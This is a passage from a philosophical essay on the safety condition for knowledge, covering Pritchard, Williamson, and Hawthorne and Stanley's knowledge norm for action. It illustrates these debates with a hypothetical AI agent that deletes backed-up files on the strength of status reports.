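In *Knowledge Under Threat*, Bogardus (2012) argues that these examples confuse being in danger with having just been in danger. If you find your gas mask moments before poison gas fills the room, you have had a narrow escape, but you can now breathe safely. Similarly, once the guest has decided against the disguise, Judy's directions will not mislead him, and once the woman has won the lottery, nobody is threatening the water. The bad cases were near earlier, but no longer are when the person forms the belief.

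This reply needs a rule about which past events to treat as settled, because if all of them are, the lucky premise based on the frozen status page also becomes safe. Bogardus tells us to ignore whether the belief is true and ask what the method would produce. But in the water case, the belief's being true is the same fact as the water's being pure, and he needs to treat that fact as settled.

Under the rule Mark McBride proposes in his chapter *Safety*, an earlier event can make the bad cases remote if it secures the good outcome and is not itself a matter of luck. A considered decision qualifies, so the guest's belief is safe. If Judy instead tosses a coin to decide whether to have the party moved, and it lands the right way, the guest doesn't know where the party is. McBride leans the same way if the guest tosses a coin to decide about the disguise, but Comesaña disagrees. Either way, the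 guest arrives as himself and hears the truth from Judy, and it would be odd if his knowledge of where the party was depended on how he had chosen his costume. The rule also doesn't help with the water, which stayed pure only because of a lottery win.

Bogardus doesn't defend safety in the end, because he has a counterexample in which the danger is still present. The most accurate clock in the world hangs in Smith's office. This morning there is a radioactive isotope near it, which could decay at any moment and would then freeze the clock at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she arrives at 8:22, while the clock is still running, and reads the right time. Her belief is unsafe, because she could easily have arrived two minutes later and found the clock frozen. But she has read an accurate clock that is working properly, and Bogardus finds it obvious that she knows the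 time. He compares her method to a bridge that is in danger of collapse but is still a good bridge in many ways.

A defender of safety can describe the method more narrowly. Smith relied on a *working* clock, so cases where the clock has frozen involve a different method and don't count. Fernando Broncano-Berrocal has defended safety this way, and Bogardus and Marxen (2013) reply in *Yes, Safety is in Danger* that his central claim has four implausible implications. If the state of the clock is part of Smith's method, then perhaps the barn's being real is part of Barney's, and safety can no longer explain why Barney lacks knowledge. The defender could rule that a method never includes the fact that the belief is about. That resolves the barn case, but the water case is then a problem again, because the toxin would have changed only the water.

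The simplest reply is that nobody in these examples has knowledge. This is tempting in Smith's case, but much less so in the case of the cancelled update, where the agent relied on a proper check of a proper backup. If a near miss that afternoon is enough to deprive the agent of knowledge, then people know much less than they think, since few of us know what nearly went wrong with the instruments we rely on.

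Sosa, who introduced the conditional, eventually gave up the requirement. In his counterexample, you see a red surface in white light, but a jokester controls both the surface and the light and could just as easily have shown you a white surface in red light. Sosa thought it plausible that you know the surface is red. Comesaña's *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases* compares this example with Harry Frankfurt's 1969 argument about free will. In a Frankfurt-style case, a neuroscientist is ready to make Abe decide to raise his arm if he shows any sign of not doing so. Abe decides to raise it on his own, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Abe could not have refrained, yet he is responsible for what he did. Responsibility seems to depend on what actually led to the action, and perhaps knowledge depends on what actually led to the belief, rather than on what the jokester might have done.

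Comesaña warns that nearby cases can still matter. On Sosa's later view, you know something only if you are right because you used a competence, and a disposition is a competence only if it would not easily lead you into error in normal conditions. Safety is therefore still a test of the competence. However, Sosa seems willing to accept that "normal conditions" has to be explained in terms of knowledge, in which case safety can't be used to define knowledge.

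Each of these replies has a drawback, but an operator can learn something from the cancelled update without choosing between them. Although the agent's premise was fine tonight, the procedure that almost installed the update was flawed. Investigators would miss that flaw if they asked only whether the agent knew the backup was complete.

### A broken thermometer that is always right

Whether a safe truth is enough for knowledge is easier to decide. In an example from Pritchard, Temp checks the temperature of a room by looking at a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, and its reading fluctuates at random within a certain range. But someone hidden in the room controls the heating and makes the temperature match the reading whenever Temp looks. Temp has no reason to suspect any of this.

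Temp's beliefs about the temperature are always true and could not easily have been false. Globalising safety, which dealt with the broken calculator and other problems about necessary truths, makes no difference here, because every belief Temp forms from the thermometer is true. Yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature. Pritchard argues that the fit between belief and fact runs in the wrong direction, because the temperature follows the thermometer when Temp's beliefs should be following the temperature.

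Pritchard concludes from this that safety isn't enough for knowledge, and that the person's success must also be the product of cognitive ability. He takes an ability to be at least a reliable disposition to form beliefs that fits in with the person's other ways of forming them. This condition also deals with Alvin, whose brain lesion causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. His belief is bound to be true, but not because of any ability. The ability condition can't replace safety, because Roddy and Barney use good eyesight and are still right only by luck. Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes this as a change of mind. In 2005 Pritchard had defended an account based on safety alone, and within a few years he was giving the two conditions equal weight.

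One could dispute the verdict on Temp. A thermostat's dial is a decent guide to a room's temperature, even though the temperature follows the dial. But people who rely on the dial usually understand, at least roughly, that it controls the heating, whereas Temp wrongly thinks his instrument responds to the room. His mistake about how the device works may therefore matter more, and the direction of fit less, than Pritchard suggests.

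Hawthorne doubts that an ability requirement can distinguish knowledge from true belief that falls short of it. According to 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, he points out that we often learn things from other people while contributing very little ourselves. If knowledge requires ability, then, it must require too little to make that distinction. He also imagines an angel who makes sure that a traveller sees only the one real barn among the fakes. The traveller's eyesight and the angel both contribute a great deal, and it is hard to say how much credit each should have.

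An AI agent makes this problem worse because its tools do most of the checking. When the agent reads the word "complete", it uses the same ability whether or not the tool that produced the word is working. For the ability condition to distinguish these cases, we would have to treat the ability as belonging to the agent and the tool together. That seems reasonable for an agent that chooses and runs its own checks, but it makes the agent's knowledge depend on equipment it may be unable to inspect.

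### Variant E: the watcher

In variant E, a fifth version of the backup story, the status tool is broken and always shows "complete". The operator's system also has a watcher, a separate process that looks for missing files each night and finishes any incomplete backup before the agent reads the status. The agent doesn't know about the watcher. It reads "complete", believes the backup is complete, and deletes the originals.

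As long as the watcher is dependable, the premise is a safe truth. An internalist would call it justified, because the agent can point to a status report it has no reason to doubt. A reliabilist would probably agree, because reading the status in this system always leads to a true belief. But the agent is in Temp's position. The report doesn't respond to the backup, and the watcher makes the backup match the report.

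This does the operator no harm on nights when the watcher is running. To see what happens when the watcher stops, we can reuse the earlier figures, in which 10 of 1,000 backups fail and a live tool catches 9 of them but raises 10 false alarms. We assume the watcher never fails while it is running, and the agent deletes the originals whenever it reads "complete".

| Over 1,000 nights | Dead tool | Live tool |
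|---|---|---|
| Watcher running: deletions without a complete backup | 0 | 0 |
| Watcher running: nights the disk stays full for no reason | 0 | about 10 |
| Watcher removed: deletions without a complete backup | 10 | 1 |
| Watcher removed: nights the disk stays full for no reason | 0 | 10 |

While the watcher is running, the dead tool does slightly better, because it never raises a false alarm. After someone removes the watcher, the agent with the dead tool destroys files on ten nights instead of one. The agent could not detect the change from anything it reads. Testing would have given little warning either, since a thousand trials with the watcher running would have produced a perfect record.

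This loss is also partly a loss of safety. Once the watcher is gone, the premise is unsafe by the strict definition, even on nights when it is true. If an engineer clearing out unused processes could easily have removed the watcher last week, the premise was already unsafe then. So variant E is a counterexample only if we stipulate that the watcher is very secure, and Pritchard makes the same kind of stipulation about Temp's helper. But then the safety of the agent's premise comes entirely from a process that the agent doesn't know about and couldn't take to another system. An agent with a live tool has an imperfect way of telling complete backups from incomplete ones, and it keeps that ability if it is moved to a server with no watcher.

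Knowledge would not protect the agent from every change of this kind. A live tool can break too, and the agent might keep trusting it.

### Adding justification to safety

Variant E shows that a belief can be true, safe and justified without being knowledge. 3:16 AM reports a more general argument by Hawthorne against combining the two standards. Suppose someone has a safe but unjustified belief in p and a justified but unsafe belief in q, and infers "p or q" from them. The new belief is safe because of p and justified because of q. Yet it doesn't seem to be knowledge, because neither of the beliefs behind it was good enough.

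This can easily come up in practice. Suppose the agent is allowed to delete the originals if either of two disks holds a copy. It believes the first disk holds one because of a learned cue it can't explain, as in variant D. It believes the second disk does too because of a frozen status page, as in variant B. It concludes that at least one copy exists.

That conclusion could not easily have been false, because the cue would not have misled the agent. The agent can also show a reviewer the status page as grounds for the conclusion, but the status page is not what makes it safe.

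The argument depends on what justification is. A reliabilist would say that the belief based on the cue was justified from the start, and might well count it as knowledge, so the argument would need a different p to pose a problem for a reliabilist. Someone who wants to keep both conditions could also require the same grounds to make a belief both justified and safe. That blocks the inference about the two disks but not variant E, where the agent's only ground, the status report, leads to a true belief in every nearby case. The example gives the operator a reason to check each premise before the agent combines them, because the combination can pass a test that both premises would fail.

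### Williamson's alternative

Williamson avoids these difficulties by not trying to define knowledge. He uses judgements about knowledge to decide which cases are similar enough, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his version of safety a circular necessary condition. As Bogardus points out, such a condition cannot have counterexamples. For example, if we decide that the party guest knows where the party is, we thereby decide that the case in which he wears the disguise is not similar enough to count.

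The condition can still tell us something about how knowledge works, even if it sounds empty. Suppose a disk has 100 gigabytes free and the agent's gauge, which can be off by up to 5 gigabytes either way, shows 100. The agent can know that at least 90 gigabytes are free, because this would also be true in similar cases with the same reading. It can't know that at least 99 are free, because the gauge could easily have shown the same reading with only 96 free. Knowledge from an imprecise gauge therefore needs a margin for error, and we can see this without defining either knowledge or similarity.

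3:16 AM attributes to Hawthorne the view that Williamson increasingly treats safety as a model, like those economists use. A model simplifies, and we expect it to fit some cases badly, so one counterexample doesn't refute it. This seems a fair description of what safety is good for. But we can't use the model to decide whether the agent in variant E knows anything, because we would need to settle that first to judge whether the model fits the case.

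### Five definitions for language models

Researchers asking whether language models know things have often used much simpler definitions. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five definitions from philosophy to language models and asked philosophers and computer scientists what they thought of them. Under the first, the model knows p if p is true and the model believes p, believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that contradicts p. The second is justified true belief. The third treats knowledge as basic, which they adapted to mean that p is in the model's "knowledge bank". The fourth requires the model to have reached p through intellectual virtue, aiming only at the truth. Under the fifth, the model knows p if believing p leads to correct and relevant predictions.

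Safety is not among the five definitions, although the fourth also excludes reaching the truth by accident. Some of the definitions match the philosophers' views only loosely. Fierro and colleagues credit justified true belief to Nozick, who is known for the sensitivity account of knowledge, and their "knowledge bank" is a strange version of Williamson's view.

Of the survey's 105 respondents, 50.4% considered themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists. They rated each definition from 1 to 5. The table counts 4 and 5 as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

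| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic ("knowledge bank") | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |
| *Do language models know things now?* | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
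| *Could they in theory?* | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |
| *Can non-human entities know?* | 22% no | 7% no |

These opinions came from a small sample and concerned the models of 2024. Philosophers preferred the virtue definition, which is close in spirit to Pritchard's ability condition, over justified true belief. The low score for the "knowledge bank" is probably weak evidence about support for Williamson's view, which it hardly resembles.

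Fierro and colleagues also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to show how much the choice of definition matters. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals don't lay eggs, and that platypuses do. Under the first definition, it did not know that platypuses are mammals, because its beliefs were inconsistent. It did know this under the second, because it could explain step by step why platypuses are mammals, and under the fifth, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs is right most of the time.

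Their suggested test for the virtue definition comes closest to the situation of an agent with tools. If the model draws its answer from information in its input, the testers must know that the information is reliable and show that the model used it. The agent in variant E does use the status report. Testers who judged the report by its record would find it correct a thousand times out of a thousand and conclude that the agent knew.

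## Why judge an agent's premises by safe truth?

Most philosophers who think a person needs more than justification to act on a premise have defended knowledge rather than safe truth. We can still use their examples by asking whether safe truth would explain them equally well. The best known come from *Knowledge and Action* (Hawthorne and Stanley 2008), which begins with the way people criticise one another's decisions.

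### The case for a knowledge norm

Hannah and Sarah are looking for a restaurant. Hannah follows a hunch that it is down a street on the left, but it isn't. Sarah can fairly complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, because she didn't know the restaurant was there. John gives up his health insurance because he feels healthy, and his mother tells him off because he doesn't know that he won't fall ill. A doctor uses a needle without knowing that it is clean. He is very confident that it is, and he turns out to be right, but he still seems negligent.

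Other examples involve conditional orders. A head chef tells a junior to take a cake out of the oven if it is done before she gets back. If he takes it out without knowing whether it is done, we think less of his competence, even if the cake is perfect. The backup agent has the same kind of order, since it may delete the originals only if the backup is complete.

The most direct example against justification is about a man called Mordechai, who goes missing in a war. After five years his wife reasonably assumes he is dead and remarries. Then he comes home. Hawthorne and Stanley think he can complain that she remarried without knowing he had died, and that he needn't accept her justified belief even as an excuse. Many people would surely side with the wife.

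To explain these reactions, Hawthorne and Stanley propose the *Action-Knowledge Principle*:

*Treat p as a reason for acting only if you know that p.*

Philosophers call a rule like this a knowledge norm. It still has defenders, including Simion (2025) in *Knowledge-First Epistemology*. On this view, someone who reasonably but wrongly thinks they know something has broken the rule but has a good excuse.

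The rule applies to a person's reasons as well as their actions. If someone offers you five dollars for a lottery ticket with an expected return of two dollars, you should sell, but not on the grounds that the ticket will lose. A surgeon may be right to perform a risky operation but wrong to rely on the premise that the patient will survive. Likewise, an agent can delete the right files for a bad reason, and an investigator who looks only at the result will miss the bad reason.

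Knowing that p doesn't always make p a reason for acting, because p may be irrelevant. Hawthorne and Stanley therefore call a choice *p-dependent* if the best option given p differs from the best option given not-p. The agent's choice depends in this way on whether the backup is complete, but not on what colour the backup disk is. This gives them the *Reason-Knowledge Principle*:

*When your choice is p-dependent, you may act on p if you know that p, and not otherwise.*

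An agent usually makes several inferences before it acts. It may infer from "the backup is complete" that "nobody needs the originals", and act on that conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* reports an argument by Clayton Littlejohn for holding inference and action to the same standard. If inference had a laxer standard, an agent could properly reach a conclusion about what it can do and then not be allowed to act on it.

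### Does safe truth give the same verdicts?

Hannah's hunch and the wife's assumption are both false, so any standard that requires truth will fault them, and these examples can't help us choose between truth, safe truth and knowledge. John's premise is more useful. If he stays well all year, his premise was true, but his mother was still right to complain. Safe truth explains why, because he could easily have fallen ill. The junior who takes out a perfect cake on a whim could easily have done so ten minutes earlier, so his premise was unsafe too.

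If the restaurant had been where Hannah guessed, her premise would have been true in every nearby case in which she had that hunch, because restaurants rarely move. Schwarz points out in *Epistemic luck* that any true belief about a matter this stable is automatically safe. To fault her lucky hunch, we have to globalise safety, as we did for the broken calculator. She could easily have had a hunch that the restaurant was to the right instead, and that belief would have been false.

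The needle case is harder. If the doctor took the needle from a tray that also held used ones, he could easily have picked up a dirty one. But suppose the supplier is so careful that no dirty needle could easily have reached the hospital. The doctor knows nothing about the supplier and assumes that needles are clean. His premise is then a safe truth, even on the globalised version, because every needle he might have picked up is clean. Yet he seems negligent, and he doesn't seem to know that the needle is clean.

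A defender of safe truth could say that this patient was never in danger and that we object to the doctor's habit, which would hurt somebody in a worse hospital. That is reasonable, but it means safe truth doesn't explain our reaction to the doctor. The stuck status tool had the same fault, since its reports could be safe just because backups rarely failed.

### The one-cent lottery ticket

You hold one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a single prize of $5,000, and someone offers you a cent for it. You reason that the ticket will lose, so you will get nothing if you keep it and a cent if you sell it, and therefore you should sell. This is absurd, because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Yet the premise that it will lose has a 99.99% chance of being true. Jessica Brown's *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* gives a version in which the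 draw has already taken place and your ticket has lost, but nobody has announced the result. The premise is then true, so requiring only that premises be true can't explain what is wrong with the reasoning.

Hawthorne and Stanley's explanation is that you don't know the ticket will lose. As with Lottie's ticket, safe truth can explain it only on the strict version, and only if a win counts as a nearby case. Pritchard counts a win as nearby, however unlikely it is. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues, against Pritchard, that considering nearby cases has no advantage over considering how probable the evidence makes a belief.

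One pair of examples does suggest that probability isn't all that matters. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares judging a ticket by the odds, as Lottie did, with reading the result in a newspaper. It sets the chance that the ticket won at one in a million in both cases, allowing for misprints. Call the person who knows only the odds Ann and the newspaper reader Ben. Ben still seems to know that his ticket lost, and Ann doesn't. The paper explains this by sensitivity. If Ben's ticket had won, the newspaper would most probably have said so, and he would have believed it. Ann would still have believed that her ticket had lost if it had won.

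Enoch and colleagues also discuss an idea from the philosopher Martin Smith that could help us decide which errors are near. If Ann's ticket wins, that needs no special explanation, but if Ben's newspaper prints the wrong numbers, there should be one. We might therefore count an error as near when it would need no special explanation. This test works badly for software. Suppose an agent assumes tonight's backup finished because 9,999 in 10,000 do. The agent is in much the same position as Ann, but almost every failed backup has an explanation, such as a dropped connection. By this test the failure would be remote, and the agent's premise would be safe even though it had checked nothing. Enoch and colleagues also find the notion of "calling for an explanation" opaque.

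A rigged lottery is a harder case for safe truth. Suppose the organiser dislikes you and would secretly have excluded any ticket you bought from the draw. Your ticket could not easily have won, so your premise that it will lose is a safe truth even on the strict version. But you still know only the odds, and selling the ticket for a cent on that premise is just as absurd. Requiring knowledge gives the right result here, since you don't know that the ticket will lose.

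A defender of safety could globalise it again. You would use the same odds to conclude that everybody else's tickets will lose, and you would be wrong about the one that wins. This gives the right verdict, but only if beliefs about other people's tickets count as relevant to a belief about yours. Zhao's examples of Roger and Stella showed how hard it is to choose the relevant beliefs without already having a view about who knows what.

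### Truth, sensitivity, safety or knowledge?

Several alternatives to safe truth also depend on facts the agent may be unable to check. The table applies four standards to some of these examples and to two from earlier, Ernie's bag of rubbish and the cancelled software update. It uses the strict, globalised version of safety.

| Premise | Bare truth | Sensitive belief | Safe truth | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
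| Mordechai is dead (he is alive) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The restaurant is on the left (a lucky hunch) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The ticket has lost (judged by the odds) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The needle is clean (careful supplier, no check) | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Ernie's bag is in the basement | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The backup is complete (update cancelled just in time) | Passes | Probably passes | Disputed | Passes |

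Requiring only that a premise be true is too lenient, although the philosopher Matthew Weiner has defended truth as a norm for assertion. Defenders of this standard can say that anyone trying to rely only on truths will have to look for evidence. They can therefore criticise the careless doctor, but they can't fault his premise.

If the backup agent could act only on sensitive beliefs, it could never delete anything, although sensitivity agrees with knowledge more often than safe truth does in this table. A moment always passes between the agent's check and the deletion, and if the backup disk failed in that moment, the agent would still believe the backup was complete. Its belief that the backup is *still* complete is therefore insensitive. But the belief is safe if the disk could not easily have failed so suddenly. This seems the best practical reason to prefer safety to sensitivity as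 a condition on premises, even though sensitivity is a better test of whether the check works.

*An epistemic modal norm of practical reasoning* (Henning 2021) lists a "Sensitive-Belief Norm" among the rivals to the knowledge norm and credits it to Enoch and colleagues. But their 2012 paper, which is about legal evidence, treats sensitivity only as one thing that makes a belief better. Courts will accept an eyewitness who is 70% reliable about which company's bus caused an accident, but not the fact that the company owns 70% of the local buses. A verdict based on ownership would be insensitive, since the court would have reached it whichever bus was involved. Enoch and colleagues nevertheless deny that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask you to choose between two legal systems for your children, one that convicts only on grounds an epistemologist would respect and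 one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think you should choose the second, which makes fewer mistakes.

Sensitivity matters to courts for a different reason, which is that it preserves people's incentive to obey the law. If 98% of a stadium crowd got in without paying and a court would convict anyone in the crowd on that figure alone, buying a ticket would not protect John from conviction.

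The choice between legal systems is also a challenge to safe truth. If error rates will be the same wherever the agents run, an operator who knows which agent destroys files less often has no reason to care whether its premises are safe. But an error rate describes only the measured cases, and the agent with the dead status tool had a perfect record until someone removed the watcher. Safe truth is worth requiring only if it gives the operator information about cases like that.

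Judging premises by safe truth can also draw attention to faults that we would miss by using a knowledge norm, such as the procedure that almost installed the bad update. Hawthorne and Stanley allow this kind of criticism. They distinguish judging a decision from judging a person's "epistemic character", and accept that someone who knows that p, and acts correctly on it, may be disposed to act disastrously in similar cases.

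### Borrowing from the debate about assertion

The developed proposals closest to a safe-truth standard concern what people may *say*. In *Assertion and safety*, Pelling (2013) argues that an assertion is proper only if it is safe, which depends on whether the speaker could easily have asserted something false in a similar case. Pritchard discusses the same subject in his chapter "Epistemic Luck, Safety, and Assertion" in *Epistemic Norms*, and Henning suggests that the debate about action could borrow a "Safe-Belief Norm" from Pritchard.

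The same rule may not suit both reports and actions. If the backup agent wrongly tells its operator that the backup is complete, it can correct itself in the next message, but it can't undo a deletion. An operator could reasonably set a stricter standard for the deletion than for the report.

We can at least restate Pelling's condition for action, so that an agent relies on p properly only if it could not easily have relied on something false in a similar case. This version doesn't require the agent to have beliefs, which is an advantage when the agent is software and also helps with an objection from Henning. He imagines having strong evidence that a friend is in trouble but refusing to believe it because he can't bear the thought. If he is permitted to rely only on what he believes, he isn't permitted to rely on his friend's being in trouble, and he might have no reason to help. It is absurd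 that ignoring his evidence could excuse him from helping.

The restated condition avoids that result, but it doesn't imply that he *should* rely on the evidence. An agent that reads a warning about a failing disk and then carries on with another task may be acting only on safe premises. Safe truth tests the premises an agent uses, so an investigator needs another way to find the ones it should have used. Henning's own proposal is to rely on p only if it *must* be that p, where "must" doesn't describe anyone's state of mind.

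### The road to Larissa and the burglar

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a man with a true belief about the road to Larissa will guide travellers there just as well as a man who knows the way. He then suggests that knowledge is worth more because it is tied down, whereas true beliefs tend to run away. Heil notes in *How to act on what you know* (2024) that many philosophers still hold that knowledge can guide action in a way that mere true belief can't.

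Williamson gives a modern version of this argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits*. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house for a diamond, at great risk of being caught. Williamson's explanation is that the burglar *knows* the diamond is there. If he merely had a true belief that it was in the house, perhaps because somebody had wrongly told him it was under the bed, he would have looked under the bed, found nothing, lost his belief and given up.

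Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, reply to this kind of argument using another of his examples. A man knocks at your door, and you hide. Williamson thinks that whether the man takes offence depends more on whether he knows you are in than on whether he truly believes it. If A is his taking offence, K his knowing, and B′ his having a true belief that isn't knowledge, the argument requires that

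Pr(A | K) ≫ Pr(A | B′),

where ≫ means "is much greater than". Magnus and Cohen accept that there may be some difference. When nobody answers, the man may think again and notice that his belief rested on a bad inference. If half of such beliefs collapsed in this way, and he took offence whenever his belief survived, the probabilities would be 1 for knowledge and 0.5 for mere true belief.

We can instead consider a true belief *that will survive scrutiny*. A man with such a belief will be just as offended as one who knows, and we can describe his belief without mentioning knowledge. Magnus and Cohen answer the objection that this explains his behaviour by something that hasn't happened yet. They say the belief survives before he takes offence, and whatever will make it survive is already present when he knocks. They add that knowledge doesn't always last either, since the man could forget.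 They don't discuss the burglar, but the same reply applies to him. If his belief would survive a look under the bed, he will keep searching.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to recover a lost file from 200 backup archives, and the file is in archive 147. One agent believes the file exists because an index wrongly lists it under archive 12. It opens archive 12, finds nothing and reports that the file is gone. A second agent has read a reliable log showing that the backup job wrote the file to one of the 200 archives, so it searches until it finds the file. But a third agent, which obstinately assumes that every lost file is somewhere in the archives, will find it too.

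Magnus and Cohen seem to be right about this one search. Both successful agents succeed because the file is there and they don't give up. Over many searches the two differ, because the obstinate agent will also open all 200 archives to look for files that nobody ever backed up. Its premise is unsafe, while that of the agent with the log is safe. Yet a safe premise wouldn't have stopped the better-informed agent from giving up at archive 90 because of a misleading error message. The argument from lasting success therefore supports asking for both safe premises and *belief stability*, since neither guarantees the other. Belief stability is how far an agent keeps to the same answer when the context changes or it comes under pressure.

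### False premises that work

Safe truth, sensitive belief and knowledge all require a premise to be true, but people often act successfully on false premises. In *Not-Exact-Truths, Pragmatic Encroachment and the Epistemic Norm of Practical Reasoning*, Shaffer (2012) imagines Robin, a physics student who knows nothing about archery. Robin can bet $50 that he will shoot an arrow past a marker 30 yards away. He uses Newton's laws to work out that the arrow will fly at least 100 yards, takes the bet and wins. His reasoning seems perfectly rational, although he knows that Newton's laws are, strictly speaking, false.

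A natural reply is that Robin is really relying on the premise that Newton's laws are close enough for this purpose, which he knows to be true. Shaffer answers with a version of the case set in 1795, when Robin has good reason to think Newton's laws are exactly true and so doesn't believe that they are merely close. He makes the same calculation, and his reasoning seems just as rational. Shaffer concludes that a premise only needs to be approximately true, as long as the person is justified in believing that it is at least approximately true.

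But Robin should take the bet even if Newton's laws are slightly wrong, because the arrow only has to pass 30 yards and his calculation leaves 70 yards to spare. By Hawthorne and Stanley's definition, his choice doesn't seem to be p-dependent when p is the exact truth of Newton's laws, so the Reason-Knowledge Principle doesn't rule out his reasoning. The Action-Knowledge Principle isn't restricted to p-dependent choices, so it still counts against him. A defender of safe truth can avoid the problem by applying the test to the claim that the arrow will pass the marker, since the decision depends on that claim and it could not easily have been false.

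Shaffer anticipates this reply and moves the marker to 100 yards. Robin takes ten practice shots, which he measures at between 100.0 and 100.3 yards, and concludes that his next arrow will travel at least 100 yards. He bets and wins. His conclusion could easily have been false, but Shaffer thinks Robin's reasoning is still rational.

This example is less convincing. Robin doubles his money if he wins, so he needs only a better than even chance, and he could have relied on the premise that the arrow would *probably* go far enough. Hawthorne and Stanley treat ordinary decisions under uncertainty this way. Someone who takes an umbrella may be acting on the knowledge that rain is fairly likely, not on the premise that it will rain. If Robin instead takes it as given that the arrow will go far enough, he should also be willing to bet his house to win a cent. His reasoning then has the same fault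 as the reasoning for selling the lottery ticket, even though the bet he took was a good one.

In "Epistemically flawless false beliefs", Kate Nolfi goes further than Shaffer and argues that if the job of belief is to help us act well, a false belief that does this job need not have any epistemic flaw. The "close enough" reply can still be made to her examples, but it has to specify the purpose for which the premise is close enough. Suppose the backup agent rounds the size of each of 13 folders to 12 gigabytes and calculates that it needs 156 gigabytes. If the folders are really 12.1 gigabytes each, it needs 157.3. The error doesn't matter on a disk with 200 gigabytes free. But if the agent saves "each folder is 12 gigabytes" in its notes, and a later job relies on that figure to copy the folders to a disk with 157 gigabytes free, the copy will be incomplete.

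## Why judge an agent's premises by justification?

Defenders of justification would judge a premise by the grounds the agent had for it. They argue that an agent has only its grounds to go on, that it is unfair to fault an agent for facts nobody could expect it to discover, and that agents with the same evidence deserve the same verdict. For example, an agent might run out of disk space because its notes gave rounded folder sizes. It relied on a false premise, but if nothing in the notes pointed to the rounding, it is hard to say what the agent should have done differently.

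### What an agent can tell

Suppose an operator tells the backup agent to delete the originals only if its belief that the backup is complete is a safe truth. The agent would read the same word, "complete", from a live service, a frozen page or a faulty tool, so the instruction doesn't help it decide. It could much more easily follow an instruction to delete only after a status report that is less than ten minutes old and gives the right file count. A rule that depends on facts the agent can't observe can be useless even if obeying it would give perfect results. For example, the most efficient policy would be to run a slow, thorough check only on nights when the backup had failed, but the agent would have to know that the backup had failed before running the check.

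The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig thinks guiding people is central to the purpose of norms. As Henning reports, he thinks norms matter most when people have to decide for themselves what to say or treat as a reason. If people usually can't tell whether they meet a proposed standard, they will have to follow some other rule, and that rule has at least as good a claim to be the norm.

This argument is stronger against safety than against truth. To find out whether the backup is complete, the agent only has to investigate the backup. Safety also depends on how easily the backup could have failed and what the page would have shown if it had. The agent can investigate some of this, for example by checking when the page last refreshed, but it can rarely settle all of it.

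The argument also counts against justification. Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are, and he argues that no condition is luminous. Hawthorne and Stanley use this to defend their knowledge norm. They point out that even someone who acts on their own degrees of confidence could be certain about something and still have some doubt that they were certain. Justification is no easier to recognise. On a reliabilist view, the agent would need to know how often its tool is right to recognise that it is justified. On an internalist view, it has access to its grounds, but it may misjudge whether a ten-minute-old report is good enough to justify a deletion.

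So no standard would qualify if an agent always had to be able to tell that it had met the standard. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because an agent will usually be right about what a report contained and less often right about whether the service behind it was working. A rule about the report will therefore usually guide the agent better than a rule about the service.

### The surgeon and the switched labels

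The argument from fairness often starts from a case of Williamson's, which Cohen and Comesaña (2013) discuss in detail in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*. A competent, careful surgeon gives a patient a lethal drug because a lab technician with a grievance has switched the labels on two bottles. The surgeon's premise that the bottle contained the right drug was false, but the surgeon reasoned well, and it seems unfair to fault that reasoning because of what the technician did. The backup agent is in the same position when a tool with an excellent record wrongly reports a complete backup.

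Williamson answers that the surgeon has a "cast-iron excuse" for killing the patient but no justification. He treats beliefs the same way. In his strict sense, a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge, and a reasonable person whose belief falls short of knowledge has an excuse. Littlejohn, in *A justification for excuses*, calls this the knowledge view of justification and expects most readers to sympathise with Jessica Brown's criticisms of it.

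To make room for such excuses, philosophers distinguish *primary propriety*, which an agent has if it complies with the norm itself, from *secondary propriety*, which it has if it does what we can reasonably expect of someone trying to comply. In Henning's formulation, if a norm lets you rely on p only when some condition holds, you are reasonable in relying on p if and only if you have justification to believe that the condition holds. If the norm is safe truth, the agent with the frozen page breaks it but is still reasonable if it has good grounds for thinking that its premise is safe. The agent with the learned cue has no such grounds, so it isn't reasonable even though it complies with the norm.

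Some critics think this adds unnecessary senses of "proper". Jennifer Lackey accepts that someone who reasonably but wrongly thinks they are complying with a norm is blameless, but she denies that they must therefore have complied with a second norm.

Cohen and Comesaña object that the excuse itself depends on justification. They imagine a careless surgeon who assumes that the nearest bottle contains the right drug. This surgeon also gives a lethal dose while believing it is the right thing to do, but has no excuse. The careful surgeon has one because it was rational for them to think they were doing the right thing. Similarly, an agent that took the word "complete" from the first log file it found, without checking the date, would have no excuse for the deletion, however sincerely it represented the backup as complete. Cohen and Comesaña do allow other kinds of excuse. If a minor stroke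 had made the careless surgeon careless, we would excuse them too.

They also deny that success adds to justification. Suppose you and I both shoot at a terrorist who is about to blow up a school, and you hit but I miss. You do better, but you are no more justified in shooting. If believing something is a way of trying to know it, as Williamson suggests, then someone who fails to know it through bad luck can be just as justified in believing it as someone who succeeds.

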